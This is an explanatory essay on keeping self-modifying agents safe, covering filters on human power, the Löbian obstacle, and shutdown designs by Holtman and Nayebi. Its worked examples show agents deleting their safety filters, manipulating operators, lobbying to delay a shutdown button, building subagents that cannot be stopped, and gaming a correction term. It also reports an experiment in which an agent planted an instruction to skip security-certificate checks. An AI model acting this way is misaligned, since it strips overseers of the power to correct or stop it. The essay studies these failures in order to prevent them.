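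People can change this calculation by watching the agent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they notice it has removed its filter and switch it off before it gains anything, the unfiltered future is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and the agent gains nothing by removing the filter. If the chance is higher, keeping the filter is the better choice. This is an example of Bostrom's point that an agent may shape its goals to suit other people's preferences. The incentive to keep the filter lasts only as long as people can switch the agent off.

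Whether a forecast is ignorant or realistic matters for the filter as well as the optimiser. A filter with an ignorant forecast permits its own deletion, as does a filter that expects the agent to stay idle. This may do no harm if the optimiser is ignorant too, because the optimiser then values the deletion at 6 − 1 = 5 and leaves the filter alone. But a realistic optimiser deletes an ignorant filter. Designers could therefore make an agent more dangerous if they improve its predictions about itself to help with its task but don't give the filter the same predictions.

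### Three places to put the filter

Designers could put the rule inside the utility function by setting utility to zero for every future in which human power falls below the limit. A realistic agent would use this same function to judge whether to delete the rule. Deleting it and then reducing human power below the limit would score zero, so the agent would have no reason to do it.

But the rule would then work like an impact penalty, which the agent weighs against the task. A plan worth 10 if it goes well and zero if it reduces human power beats a safe plan worth 6 whenever the chance of that reduction is below 40 per cent. If the designers got the measure of human power wrong, the agent would also resist their corrections.

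The theorem assumes that utility doesn't depend on modifications, so it doesn't cover a utility function that includes Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power. That measure depends on what the agent will do later, which a modification can change. If two agents have identical histories of world actions and percepts, but one has just rewritten itself to refuse every request, people have less power in that agent's world even though it hasn't refused anything yet.

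An agent that can rewrite its own policy might still follow a rule against reducing human power, because the measure of that power would fall as soon as the agent edited itself in a harmful way. But the agent might also be able to raise its score by editing itself instead of helping people. Designers could avoid this by scoring only what people visibly manage to do, but that score would be slow to show a loss of power and would miss options that nobody used.

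**The rule could be a constraint on every action, including modifications.** The filter would screen each world action together with the next policy. It would reject the deletion because people are predicted to lose power under the edited policy, but allow an edit that only speeds up the search for good plans. The rule would stay strict, and the agent would never weigh the 9 against the 6.

The forecast is also difficult, because the filter needs a realistic prediction of an edited agent that may be more capable than the one making the prediction. The alternative is to prove in advance that the edited agent is safe, which has its own logical difficulties. A flat ban on editing the filter's code is easier to check, but it also blocks repairs and doesn't stop the agent from running an interpreter on top of that code.

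Both papers on self-improvement describe a component that decides which edits the agent makes. That component could check whether an edit would reduce human power. But it is part of what the agent can change, so it also has to screen changes to itself.

If the filter runs as a separate program on a machine that the agent can't write to, no edit to the agent's policy can remove it. People can also repair the filter without changing the agent.

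Current agents can already rewrite some of their own parts but not others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent as a frozen language model with changeable prompts, tools, code and arrangements for sub-agents. Such an agent can rewrite a filter written into its prompt, but it can't rewrite a filter on another server unless one of its tools gives it access.

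The optimiser would still gain 9 instead of 6 by disabling the program, so it has a reason to look for a way to do so by acting on the outside world. Tětek and colleagues mention several indirect forms of self-modification that would work, including manipulating the human controller, influencing the development of a future AI and exploiting bugs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that an agent may treat the process that sets its goals, including the people who enforce them, as part of the environment to shape. A separate filter would have to classify a persuasive message to its own operator as a threat to human power.

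A designer can combine these placements by putting human power in the utility function, so that the agent has less to gain from an unfiltered future, and running a separate filter that screens modifications. In the example, if the agent valued the unfiltered future at 6 instead of 10, it would get only 5 by removing the filter, so it would keep the filter.

### Small mistakes that grow

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' model to study agents with four kinds of imperfection. An agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too steeply.

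The first of these is the dangerous one. An *ε-optimiser* chooses an action whose expected discounted total is at most ε below the best possible. If it can modify itself, its expected loss at step *t* can be as large as

min(ε ÷ γ^(*t* − 1), 1 ÷ (1 − γ)).

The reason is the discounting. Measured from step 1, a loss at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t* − 1) of its full size, so a very large loss stays within ε if it comes late enough. Tětek and colleagues give an example in which each version of the agent hands over to the next. The versions behave perfectly up to a certain step, and every later version does the worst thing possible. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first 44 versions behave perfectly and the bad behavior starts at step 45, but the total loss measured from step 1 is less than 0.1 out of 10.

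The table gives the worst case for each imperfection. The error sizes are invented, and the losses come from Tětek and colleagues' formulas.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Worst-case loss | Does the bound grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly bad choices | 0.1 in the total, at the start | 0.1 out of 10 at step 1, 0.8 at step 21, all 10 from step 45 | Yes, exponentially |
| Wrong utility function | 0.01 per step | 0.2 out of 10 | No |
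| Wrong beliefs | 0.01 in the probabilities | 1.7 out of 10 | No |
| Too much discounting | γ of 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 out of 100 | No |

Agents with the last three imperfections don't get worse over time, because they still choose perfectly by their own standards and so have no reason to replace themselves with something they consider worse. The loss can still be large. In the worst case in the bottom row, the impatient agent collects everything for about six steps and almost nothing afterwards, when it could have waited six steps and collected everything from then on.

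If an agent has several of these imperfections, the bounds add up, and any error in its choices brings back the exponential growth. Discounting the future less delays the collapse. An agent that starts within 1 per cent of the best possible total could lose everything from step 45 if γ = 0.9, from step 460 if γ = 0.99, and from step 4,604 if γ = 0.999.

Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and not every such agent will perform this badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. The loss never exceeds ε when measured by the agent's own discounted total at the start. The poor performance matters if people care about the distant future and used discounting only to make the calculation manageable, which seems to be the usual situation.

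The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves also assumes that an agent that doesn't modify itself stays within ε of the best at every step, because it keeps the same way of making decisions. Nothing guarantees this after a modification. An unmodified policy could in principle behave well for 44 steps and then badly forever, but the definition excludes such policies.

The result suggests another weakness of putting a human-power rule inside the utility function. An agent that is only nearly optimal could install a later version that ignores human power, provided the damage came late enough for discounting to make it look small. A filter that screens every edit would avoid this problem if it checked the actual level of human power at each future step, but it could still make errors. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of damaging the filter unnoticed, the chance that it was still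 intact after 100 edits would be about 37 per cent. A filter that runs as a separate program avoids this decay as long as the agent never has to copy or rewrite it. Researchers have begun to measure how safety drifts in current agents that revise themselves.

### When an agent gains by tying its own hands

Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires a utility that doesn't depend on modifications, and some impact penalties don't meet this condition. Armstrong showed that AUP, which penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve, can make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that its preferences differ from those of its later self. Such an agent may have a reason to prevent its later self from taking certain actions, even when neither of them has any interest in those actions.

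His example is another gridworld with a blue button for the reward and a red one for the auxiliary goal. The robot starts seven squares from red. The direct route to blue takes eight turns and passes within three squares of red. A detour takes 46 turns, never brings the robot closer to red than it started, and at one point takes it 30 squares away.

If the robot can freely make itself unable to move south for 31 turns, doing so immediately reduces its ability to reach red, which lies to the south, and it incurs a single penalty. It can then walk directly to blue without further penalty, because getting closer to red no longer lets it press red any sooner. The table uses Armstrong's formulas with γ = 0.9, a blue reward of 2 and a red reward of 1.

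| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk directly to blue | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Take the detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Give up moving south, then walk directly to blue | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The robot does best by giving up an option it would never use. An ordinary agent alone in a fixed environment wouldn't gain from this, because it could just not use the option. Here, an outsider could take almost 0.05 from the robot in exchange for disabling its southward movement, even though the robot walks the same route either way. The advantage depends on the parameter values. With γ = 0.99, the direct walk without the restriction scores higher, at 1.77 compared with 1.62 for the restricted walk.

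Armstrong traced the inconsistency to the way AUP measures ability. The stepwise baseline, which changes every turn, does not explain it, because he found the same incentive under the starting-state and inaction baselines. AUP's penalty depends on the best result the agent could get with the actions available to it, so removing an action changes the penalty. If a penalty depended only on the state of the world, it would be an ordinary reward function even with a stepwise baseline, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting itself.

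He added the caveat that the restriction can be reclassified as part of the environment. Instead of saying that the robot has lost the action "move south", one can say that it has entered a state in which moving south does nothing. The penalty then depends only on states, and the robot counts as time-consistent, but it behaves exactly as before and still has an incentive to create the restriction.

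Lattimore and Hutter point out in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that discounting can also cause time-inconsistency. A human-power filter with a fixed horizon may have a similar effect. If the filter checks two steps ahead, it won't detect a takeover at step 4 today, but it would forbid the takeover at step 3. The optimiser can foresee that refusal, so it has a reason to change its later self today, while the filter still can't detect the consequences.

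An agent can also benefit people by binding its later self. In the earlier example, a filter with a realistic forecast stops the agent from taking control of a shared resource, because the agent would later refuse to hand it over. If the agent first edits its policy so that it really will hand over the resource on request, the plan passes the filter and people keep their options. The danger is that the agent will bind itself only as far as the measure requires.

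## Agents that must prove a successor safe before building it

A filter that screens self-modifications relies on predicting how the modified agent will behave, and the prediction may be wrong. Designers could instead require the agent to have a mathematical proof that a successor would respect the filter before handing over to it. Researchers at MIRI studied agents like this in the 2010s and found that an agent with the most straightforward design can't approve even an exact copy of itself. They weren't working on human-power filters, so the example below adapts their argument.

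Version 1 is a company's purchasing agent. It could hand its job to Version 2, which plans further ahead and finds better deals. A grower who supplies the company can sell to any of eight buyers, which gives her 3 bits of power. Some deals, such as exclusive contracts, would leave her with only one buyer. With a tolerance of 1 bit, a deal is safe if she still has at least four buyers. Version 2 doesn't make a deal unless it can show that the deal is safe.

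### Trusting a system without predicting its moves

Version 1 can't, in general, work out every deal that Version 2 would make and check each one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that if a parent knew what its successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be any smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

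The parent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares call this *Vingean reflection* in a 2015 paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). People reason similarly about chess computers. As the article *Vingean reflection* points out, the programmers of Deep Blue, which played the world champion Garry Kasparov, didn't know what moves it would make. But they knew how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and be good at it.

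For Version 1, the equivalent is a proof that, for every deal *d*, if Version 2 makes *d*, then *d* is safe. The proof mustn't depend on a list of the deals.

Such a proof would be easy if Version 2 only counted the grower's remaining buyers and rejected any deal that left fewer than four, because Version 1 could establish its safety by reading the code. Soares and Fallenstein similarly contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an AI general running a whole war. Version 2 is more like the general, because it has to reason about long-run effects that no checklist covers. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoid this difficulty only because they can calculate the value of every policy exactly.

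### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose both versions reason in the same *formal system*, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A common choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It can express claims about programs and proofs because numbers can encode both. T is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from its axioms.

Write S(*d*) for "deal *d* is safe" and □S(*d*) for "T contains a proof that *d* is safe". Version 2 makes a deal only when it has found such a proof. Version 1 would like to argue as follows:

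1. If Version 2 makes *d*, then □S(*d*). Version 1 can prove this from Version 2's code.
2. If □S(*d*), then S(*d*).
3. Therefore, if Version 2 makes *d*, then *d* is safe.

The second line is a claim of *soundness*: what T proves is true. It seems harmless, since Version 1 relies on T for its own decisions. But Version 1 has to prove this line inside T, and *Löb's theorem* gets in the way. For any statement φ,

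if T proves "□φ implies φ", then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove the soundness claim for a particular deal only if it can already prove that the deal is safe. To prove the claim for every deal, T would have to prove that every deal is safe, including an exclusive contract that leaves the grower with one buyer. T can presumably also prove that this contract is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proof that a successor is safe would be no evidence that the successor is safe.

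Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "□φ implies φ". Adding "φ is false" to T's axioms gives a larger system that can prove T has no proof of φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because any contradiction derived from "φ is false" would give T a proof of φ. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

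Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle*. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper in 2013, describes *tiling agents* as ones that approve building highly similar agents, so that the pattern repeats. Version 1 doesn't tile, because it can't approve Version 2 or, by the same argument, a copy of itself, which would also act on proofs in T.

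The obstacle blocks the most natural argument for trusting any successor that reasons as its parent does. This is worse than the familiar problem that some safe programs have no proof of safety, since a designer might accept losing a few of those. *a simple model of the loebstacle* reproduces the failure in a toy problem where each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or explode. A sensible sequence would continue indefinitely, but agents that share one formal system need some extra logical device before they can trust the next one.

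### A chain of weaker systems

Version 1 can prove Version 2 safe if Version 2 reasons in a weaker system than Version 1 does. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom for each deal, stating that the deal is safe if T₀ proves it safe. If Version 1 reasons in T₁ and Version 2 in T₀, the second line of the argument is an axiom, and Version 1 can complete the proof.

Version 2 then has the same problem, because it can't approve a Version 3 that uses T₀. Version 3 would have to use an even weaker theory. Designers who want nine handovers between similar agents can start with T₉ and go down one level each time. If an agent also needs a proof before it lets itself run for another day, starting with T₃₆₅ lets it run for a year.

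A large enough starting number would cover as many handovers as designers are likely to want, and the lost axioms might rarely matter for deals with growers. But each successor has to reason from weaker axioms than its parent, even though it is supposed to be more capable. If people later came to trust a stronger set of axioms, no agent in the chain could approve a successor that used it.

Logicians have devised chains of successors in which the proof strength never runs out, but some of these chains allow endless procrastination. Suppose the agent owes the grower a deposit and may return it on any day. Each version can reason that its successor will make sure she gets the money, and so do nothing itself. If every version reasons this way, she never gets it. This is a problem for a filter that requires an agent to restore people's power to its starting level, because every version could leave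 the repairs to the next.

### Proofs with an unspecified number

*Parametric polymorphism* lets every version keep the same system. The system contains a whole number, κ, whose value its axioms don't specify, and this extra rule:

if κ is above 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Version 1 can rely on a successor's proofs, but only after reducing κ by one. Suppose Version 2 takes over tomorrow and makes a deal only if it can prove that the grower will have at least four buyers from that day until κ days later. Version 1 can conclude that she will have them until κ − 1 days after tomorrow. That is κ days from today, the end of the period Version 1 has to cover, so the only day it has to check for itself is today. If κ is 0, today is the whole period. Version 2 can approve Version 3 in the same way, and the system never gets weaker.

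The rule avoids the contradiction that Löb's theorem would otherwise produce. It has no effect when κ is 0, so in that case the system's theorems are as reliable as those of ordinary arithmetic. If the theorems are true for 0, the rule is correct for 1, so they are true for 1 as well. The same reasoning extends to 2 and every later whole number.

Designers can follow that argument from outside the system and see that the grower is protected for any number of days, but the agent can't, because its system doesn't rule out κ being 0. Version 1 therefore can't count on Version 2 to meet a fixed deadline, such as returning the deposit by Friday. Even if Version 2 proves that it will, Version 1 can rely on that proof only if κ is above 0, which Version 1 can't prove.

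Version 1 also loses a day each time it relies on a proof from another program that uses the same system, even if no time passes. If a result about κ days passes through five programs in turn before reaching Version 1, Version 1 can rely on it for only κ − 5 days. Soares and Fallenstein call the solutions found in this logical setting partial, which seems fair.

### Probability instead of certainty

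Version 1 could also give up certainty and be, say, 99.9 per cent confident that a deal is safe if Version 2 has judged it safe. Löb's theorem requires a proof of the soundness claim, not just high confidence in it, so Version 1 no longer has to conclude that every deal is safe.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it was in. But a filter constrains an expected-utility maximiser without being part of its goals, so a result about the maximiser doesn't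 automatically apply to the filter.

Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. For example, a paradox arises from a sentence that is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below 1. Suppose the system knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives the sentence less than 1, it can see that the sentence is true and deserved a probability of 1. If it gives the sentence 1, it can see that the sentence is false. To avoid this, the system has to be slightly uncertain about its own probabilities.

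The remaining risk also adds up over many handovers, as it does over many edits. Designers could keep the total below 1 per cent over any number of handovers by allowing a risk of 1 in 200 for the first successor, 1 in 400 for the second, and so on. Each version could then accept only half the risk that the previous version accepted, even though the successors would presumably be getting harder to understand.

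### What a human-power filter would gain and lose

With a strict proof requirement, the filter would reject the unsafe Version 2 but also many harmless ones. It might even reject a Version 2 that differed from Version 1 only in running faster. If the filter treated tomorrow's Version 1 as a successor to today's, the agent would have to stop work, even if a grower was waiting for an order.

Designers could exempt the agent's continued operation, and perhaps small repairs, from the proof requirement, but the agent would then benefit from presenting a successor as a repair. It could also start a program that didn't count as a successor. Armstrong's boulder example showed how hard it is to define what counts. The safest rule would require a proof for every action, but then the agent could hardly do anything.

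A filter that accepts strong evidence instead of proof would allow more useful successors. But if it wrongly passes even one successor that would tie up the grower, and tying up growers gets the best prices, the agent will pick that one in the second stage.

Even a valid proof would protect people only if its assumptions were true. To prove that the grower will have four buyers, Version 1 must assume something about those buyers, such as that they won't go bankrupt or merge. If the world model leaves out mergers, the proof may be valid and the grower may still end up with one buyer. A proof also can't correct a poor measure of human power.

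One way to avoid the Löbian obstacle is to have someone other than Version 1 approve Version 2. People or a separate checking program could reason in a stronger system than either version uses and prove that the rule Version 2 follows is sound. The obstacle returns only if the agents are allowed to replace the checker. This is another reason to run the filter as a separate program.

A proof-based agent may have trouble with its second stage too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. Consider the statement "if the agent takes $5, it earns $5, and if it takes $10, it earns nothing". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The second half would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make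 it true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement, and with enough time to search it takes the $5. An agent that compared successors this way might reject a good one after proving that building it would turn out badly, which would be true only because the agent didn't build it.

### Evidence as the standard

Practical agents don't decide by formal proof. People predict their own behaviour well enough to make plans without proving that their reasoning is sound, and a machine could presumably do the same. If so, the Löbian obstacle may be a feature of an artificial model, with little bearing on real successors.

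In the abstract MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the work on the grounds that proof is the best available formal model of abstract reasoning, and note that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't respect the Vingean principle.

In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein also argue that the stakes justify formal methods, which engineers often use when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software. An agent could similarly reason informally about most things and reserve something close to proof for dangerous changes to itself. The case is strongest for an agent that changes itself very often. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a billion changes, the average risk per change has to be below about 1 in 100 billion, which no realistic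 amount of testing could establish.

This is a stronger reason to require high confidence than to use any particular logic. It also doesn't show that a proof about human power could provide that confidence, since the assumptions about buyers and contracts would still rest on ordinary evidence. Proof seems better suited to narrower properties, such as whether a successor can write to the filter's code.

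Interest in such proofs has revived. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models is a reason to revisit programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification had to come with a proof, people could establish properties of the whole system even as it changed. A company could then guarantee that no version of its purchasing agent bypassed the filter, even if nobody could prove that the filter measured the grower's options correctly.

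Recent surveys of self-improving AI put more weight on evidence than on proof. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence and working safeguards across successive versions, including when a system revises its own method of improvement. By this standard, people could trust Version 2 if it kept passing independent tests over many updates and they could inspect and reverse its changes. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here because Version 1 doesn't have to prove that Version 2 is safe. But Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification, so the safeguards need to be checked again.

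Pu and colleagues found that researchers studying systems that reuse a revised improvement method focus more on capability gains than on whether constraints survive and people can still intervene. Another 2026 survey they discuss found little evidence of successful repairs across successive versions.

Evidence can also mislead. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can rewrite both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would normally reject. The first agent responded by adding a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without such certificates. A proof requirement would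 have blocked the instruction only if someone had listed certificate checking among the properties every successor must keep.

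## Holtman's and Nayebi's designs for keeping subagents correctable

People will probably want to be able to switch off an agent's successors, whatever else they want from them. The ability to stop and correct a system is part of human power because it lets people choose whether the system keeps running.

A human-power filter could undervalue this ability. Suppose a company manager can reach eight outcomes, four with the company's purchasing agent running and four with it stopped. If the agent starts a subagent that takes over the purchasing and ignores stop commands, the manager can reach only four. That is a loss of 1 bit, which a filter with a 1-bit tolerance would allow. The count also doesn't reflect that people most need an off switch when an agent does something nobody predicted.

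Researchers have studied this ability separately and call it *corrigibility*. A corrigible agent cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist.

### The five demands

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that meets five demands:

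1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only to the extent that they, too, shut down on command.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious design gives the agent its normal goal until someone presses the button and then rewards it for shutting down. The size of that reward affects whether the agent tries to influence the press. Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 from its normal work and the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed. If shutting down earns 0, the agent would give up almost 5 to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns 20, the agent would prefer that someone press the button, and might do something alarming to get them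 to press it. If shutting down earns 10, the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

Indifference satisfies the demands about the button but makes the demand about subagents harder to meet, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses its button has little reason to make sure that its subagents obey theirs. None of the designs that Soares and colleagues examined met all five demands.

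They also considered penalising the agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons. They rejected this because the agent would still have an incentive to do what the penalty forbids, and would search for ways to do it that the designers' definitions had missed. They thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search would probably fail. They compared the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread, where it would compete with the heating coil. The same criticism applies to a human-power filter if the optimiser it constrains would do better without it.

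### Holtman's correction layer

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) adds a *correction layer* to the agent's reward function. He tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory and builds ten cars per step. The agent earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People slowly discover that petrol cars have drawbacks, and after six steps they press a button that changes the agent's goal, so that each new petrol car reduces its reward by 2. The agent can lobby to delay the button press or bring it forward, but it builds one fewer car for each round of lobbying.

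The simulated agent predicts everything perfectly because it plans with a copy of the simulator's physics. Without the layer, it lobbied to delay the button press whenever lobbying had any effect. When each round of lobbying gained it at least one and a half steps, people never got to press the button during the factory's 25-step lifetime.

The layer gives the agent a one-off reward at the moment someone presses the button:

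correction = V(old goal) − V(new goal).

V(old goal) is what the agent would have earned from then on if it had kept its old goal. V(new goal) is what an agent with only the new goal would earn. If the factory runs forever and γ is 0.9, the value used in the simulations, ten petrol cars per step are worth 200 in total and ten electric cars are worth 100, so the correction is 100. The agent also earns 100 from electric cars, so its total is 200, the same as if nobody had pressed the button.

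With the layer, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones. It never lobbied in these runs, no matter how effective lobbying was.

As an odd side effect, the layer makes the agent plan almost as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation, the agent stopped production to improve its petrol line just before the button press, and never used the improved line.

### Why the agent protects the layer

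The layer is part of the reward function, so the agent uses it to judge any change to itself. Suppose the agent could hand over to a successor that would keep building petrol cars after the button press. Under the agent's present reward function, building those cars would earn −20 per step, or −200 in total. The correction would still be 100, because it depends on what an agent that followed the new goal would earn. The total would be −100 instead of 200. The agent therefore rejects the successor if there is any chance that someone will press the button.

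Holtman proves that this incentive exists under his assumptions. In a simulation, he let the agent change the reward it would get for petrol cars after the button press. The agent refused any change that would have made petrol cars at least as attractive as electric ones, and was indifferent to a smaller change that would not have changed its behaviour.

Most agents that protect their goals also resist people's attempts to correct those goals, but this one doesn't, because the goal it protects already includes the correction.

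The agent will still give up the layer if it is offered enough in return. Holtman simulated a cat that offers the agent new petrol cars in return for removing the correction. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the cat had to offer 5,000 more cars. But a penalty this large may lead the agent to use a lot of resources protecting its reward function from unlikely events such as meteorite strikes. Anyone could also extort a couple of cars from the agent by making a barely credible threat to alter the function.

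The layer doesn't protect the button itself. The simulated agent was indifferent to disabling the button when this left production unchanged, but preferred to press or disable it when doing so raised that step's production by 1 per cent. Holtman's remedy is to make tampering difficult. For example, an operations centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat silence as a button press. To disable the button, the agent would have to forge the signature or attack the centre.

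### Subagents without a stop function

In another simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. The agent can choose a subagent that stops when the agent sends a signal or one that never stops, and both cost the same.

| Agent | Does it lobby? | Does it avoid an unstoppable petrol-car line? | Does it avoid an unstoppable engine line? |
|---|---|---|---|
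| No correction layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correction layer | No | No, it is indifferent | No |
| Correction layer and minimum-performance rule | No | Yes | No |
| Correction at 90 per cent of full size | A little | Yes | No |

The agent without a layer chooses the stoppable line because it expects petrol cars to cost it money later. For the agent with the layer, the full correction makes up for that loss. The layer that makes the main agent correctable therefore removes a reason to keep its subagents stoppable.

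Holtman restores that reason with a minimum-performance rule: the agent loses 10,000 if V(new goal) falls below 5. If the factory runs forever, an unstoppable line of ten petrol cars subtracts 20 per step, while electric cars add 10. V(new goal) is then −100, so the agent avoids building the line. With a stoppable line, V(new goal) is 80, because the line runs for one step before the stop signal arrives.

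The rule catches only large losses. An unstoppable line that made four petrol cars per step would subtract 8 per step and leave V(new goal) at 20, which is above the threshold. The agent would again be indifferent between a line that stops and one that doesn't. A higher threshold would catch more of these cases, but the agent would then have to devote more resources to protecting its future performance.

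Holtman points out a gap, shown in the last column of the table. If the second line builds petrol engines instead of whole cars, none of the four agents has an incentive from its reward function to give that line a stop function. The new goal counts only finished cars, so building engines doesn't lower the agent's reward.

### Would an agent keep control of what it builds?

Holtman replies that a capable agent will usually have an incentive to control its subagents anyway. It can't be sure which tasks will be useful later, so a subagent is more useful if the agent can stop and redirect it. He expects this to hold even if the controls have some disadvantages, and he relies on it to conclude that his design meets the requirement about subagents.

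The argument is reasonable for an ordinary agent in a changing world, but it depends on how much utility the agent loses by including a stop function. Suppose including one lowers the agent's utility by 1, there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent will want to redirect the engine line, and redirecting it would add 5. The expected gain from the stop function is then only 0.5, so the agent leaves it out.

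The correction layer also weakens the argument. The most predictable reason to redirect the engine line is that people will turn against petrol cars and press the button, but the agent invests almost as if that will never happen. It would therefore keep control of the line only if it had some other reason to expect a change of plan.

People may lose control of a subagent even if the agent keeps it. After the button press, the agent can stop the engine line, but it has no reason to unless it can use the line's workers and materials to make electric cars. An agent under AUP may even prefer to give up control of its subagent, as Armstrong's robot does when its subagent walks past the red button.

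Holtman suggests several ways to strengthen the incentive. Society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without, so that an agent buying parts on the open market would choose them. Designers could also penalize the agent for any unstoppable subagent it created, but they would have to define "created" and "stopped" with few loopholes. In his example, the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. When someone presses the button, the agent can stop paying, but it isn't clear that it should disband the club or prevent the members from continuing with their own money. Under a human-power filter, disbanding the club would itself count as a loss of power.

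He also proposes replacing the shutdown goal with one that makes the agent accept new instructions. People who discovered the engine line could then tell the agent to stop it, even if the agent's designers hadn't foreseen it. This is more practical than defining shutdown perfectly, but it works only if somebody can still stop the line.

Holtman's evidence that he meets the demand about subagents therefore varies in strength. He has a proof for successors, given his assumptions, and simulations for subagents that do the main task. For subagents that do part of it, he relies on how he expects capable agents to behave, and he acknowledges that stopping these subagents safely needs more work.

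### A machine that exploits the correction

An agent can also defeat the layer by building a machine that never acts. Holtman discovered this while working on his proof, which required assuming that nothing outside the agent can detect which reward function it has.

If that assumption fails, the agent can build a device that reads its reward function and blocks electric car production if the function contains the new goal without the layer. The real agent's function always includes the layer, so the device never goes off. But V(new goal) is calculated for an imaginary agent without the layer, and the device would stop that agent from building any electric cars. V(new goal) therefore falls from 100 to 0, the correction rises from 100 to 200, and the real agent ends up with 300 instead of 200. It now gains from an early button press, and in the simulations it lobbied for one.

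Holtman fixed this by revising the correction so that no device can read the imaginary agent's reward function. His revised proof still assumes that the agent can always keep its reward function intact while doing what is best by that function. That assumption fails if someone offers the agent a large enough bribe or destroys the function by force.

A human-power filter has a similar weakness, because it also compares each action with a hypothetical world. Suppose an agent builds a device that will take away people's options whenever the agent does nothing. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the comparison world now includes that loss, so other harmful actions can pass. Idle rollouts would detect the device when the agent builds it, if they run long enough to trigger it.

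### Nayebi's ranked goals

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies more on people. The agent is supposed to ask for approval before every action, and a person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent has five goals, ranked by importance.

| Goal | Score in each round |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for asking for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
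| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals |
| Task | Any value between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights w₁ to w₅ fall from top to bottom and must satisfy three further conditions:

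- w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅
- w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅
- w₄ > (2B ÷ c) × w₅

The argument works only if c is the smallest penalty that any impact can incur. With B = 1 and c = 1, the weights 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1 are enough. An agent that acts without approval then scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, even if it tells the truth, has no impact and does the task perfectly. If it asks for approval, it scores at least 10 − 6 − 4 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task, so it always asks. Nayebi uses similar comparisons to show that, in a game with one round, the best policy also tells the truth, avoids impact and only then pursues the task.

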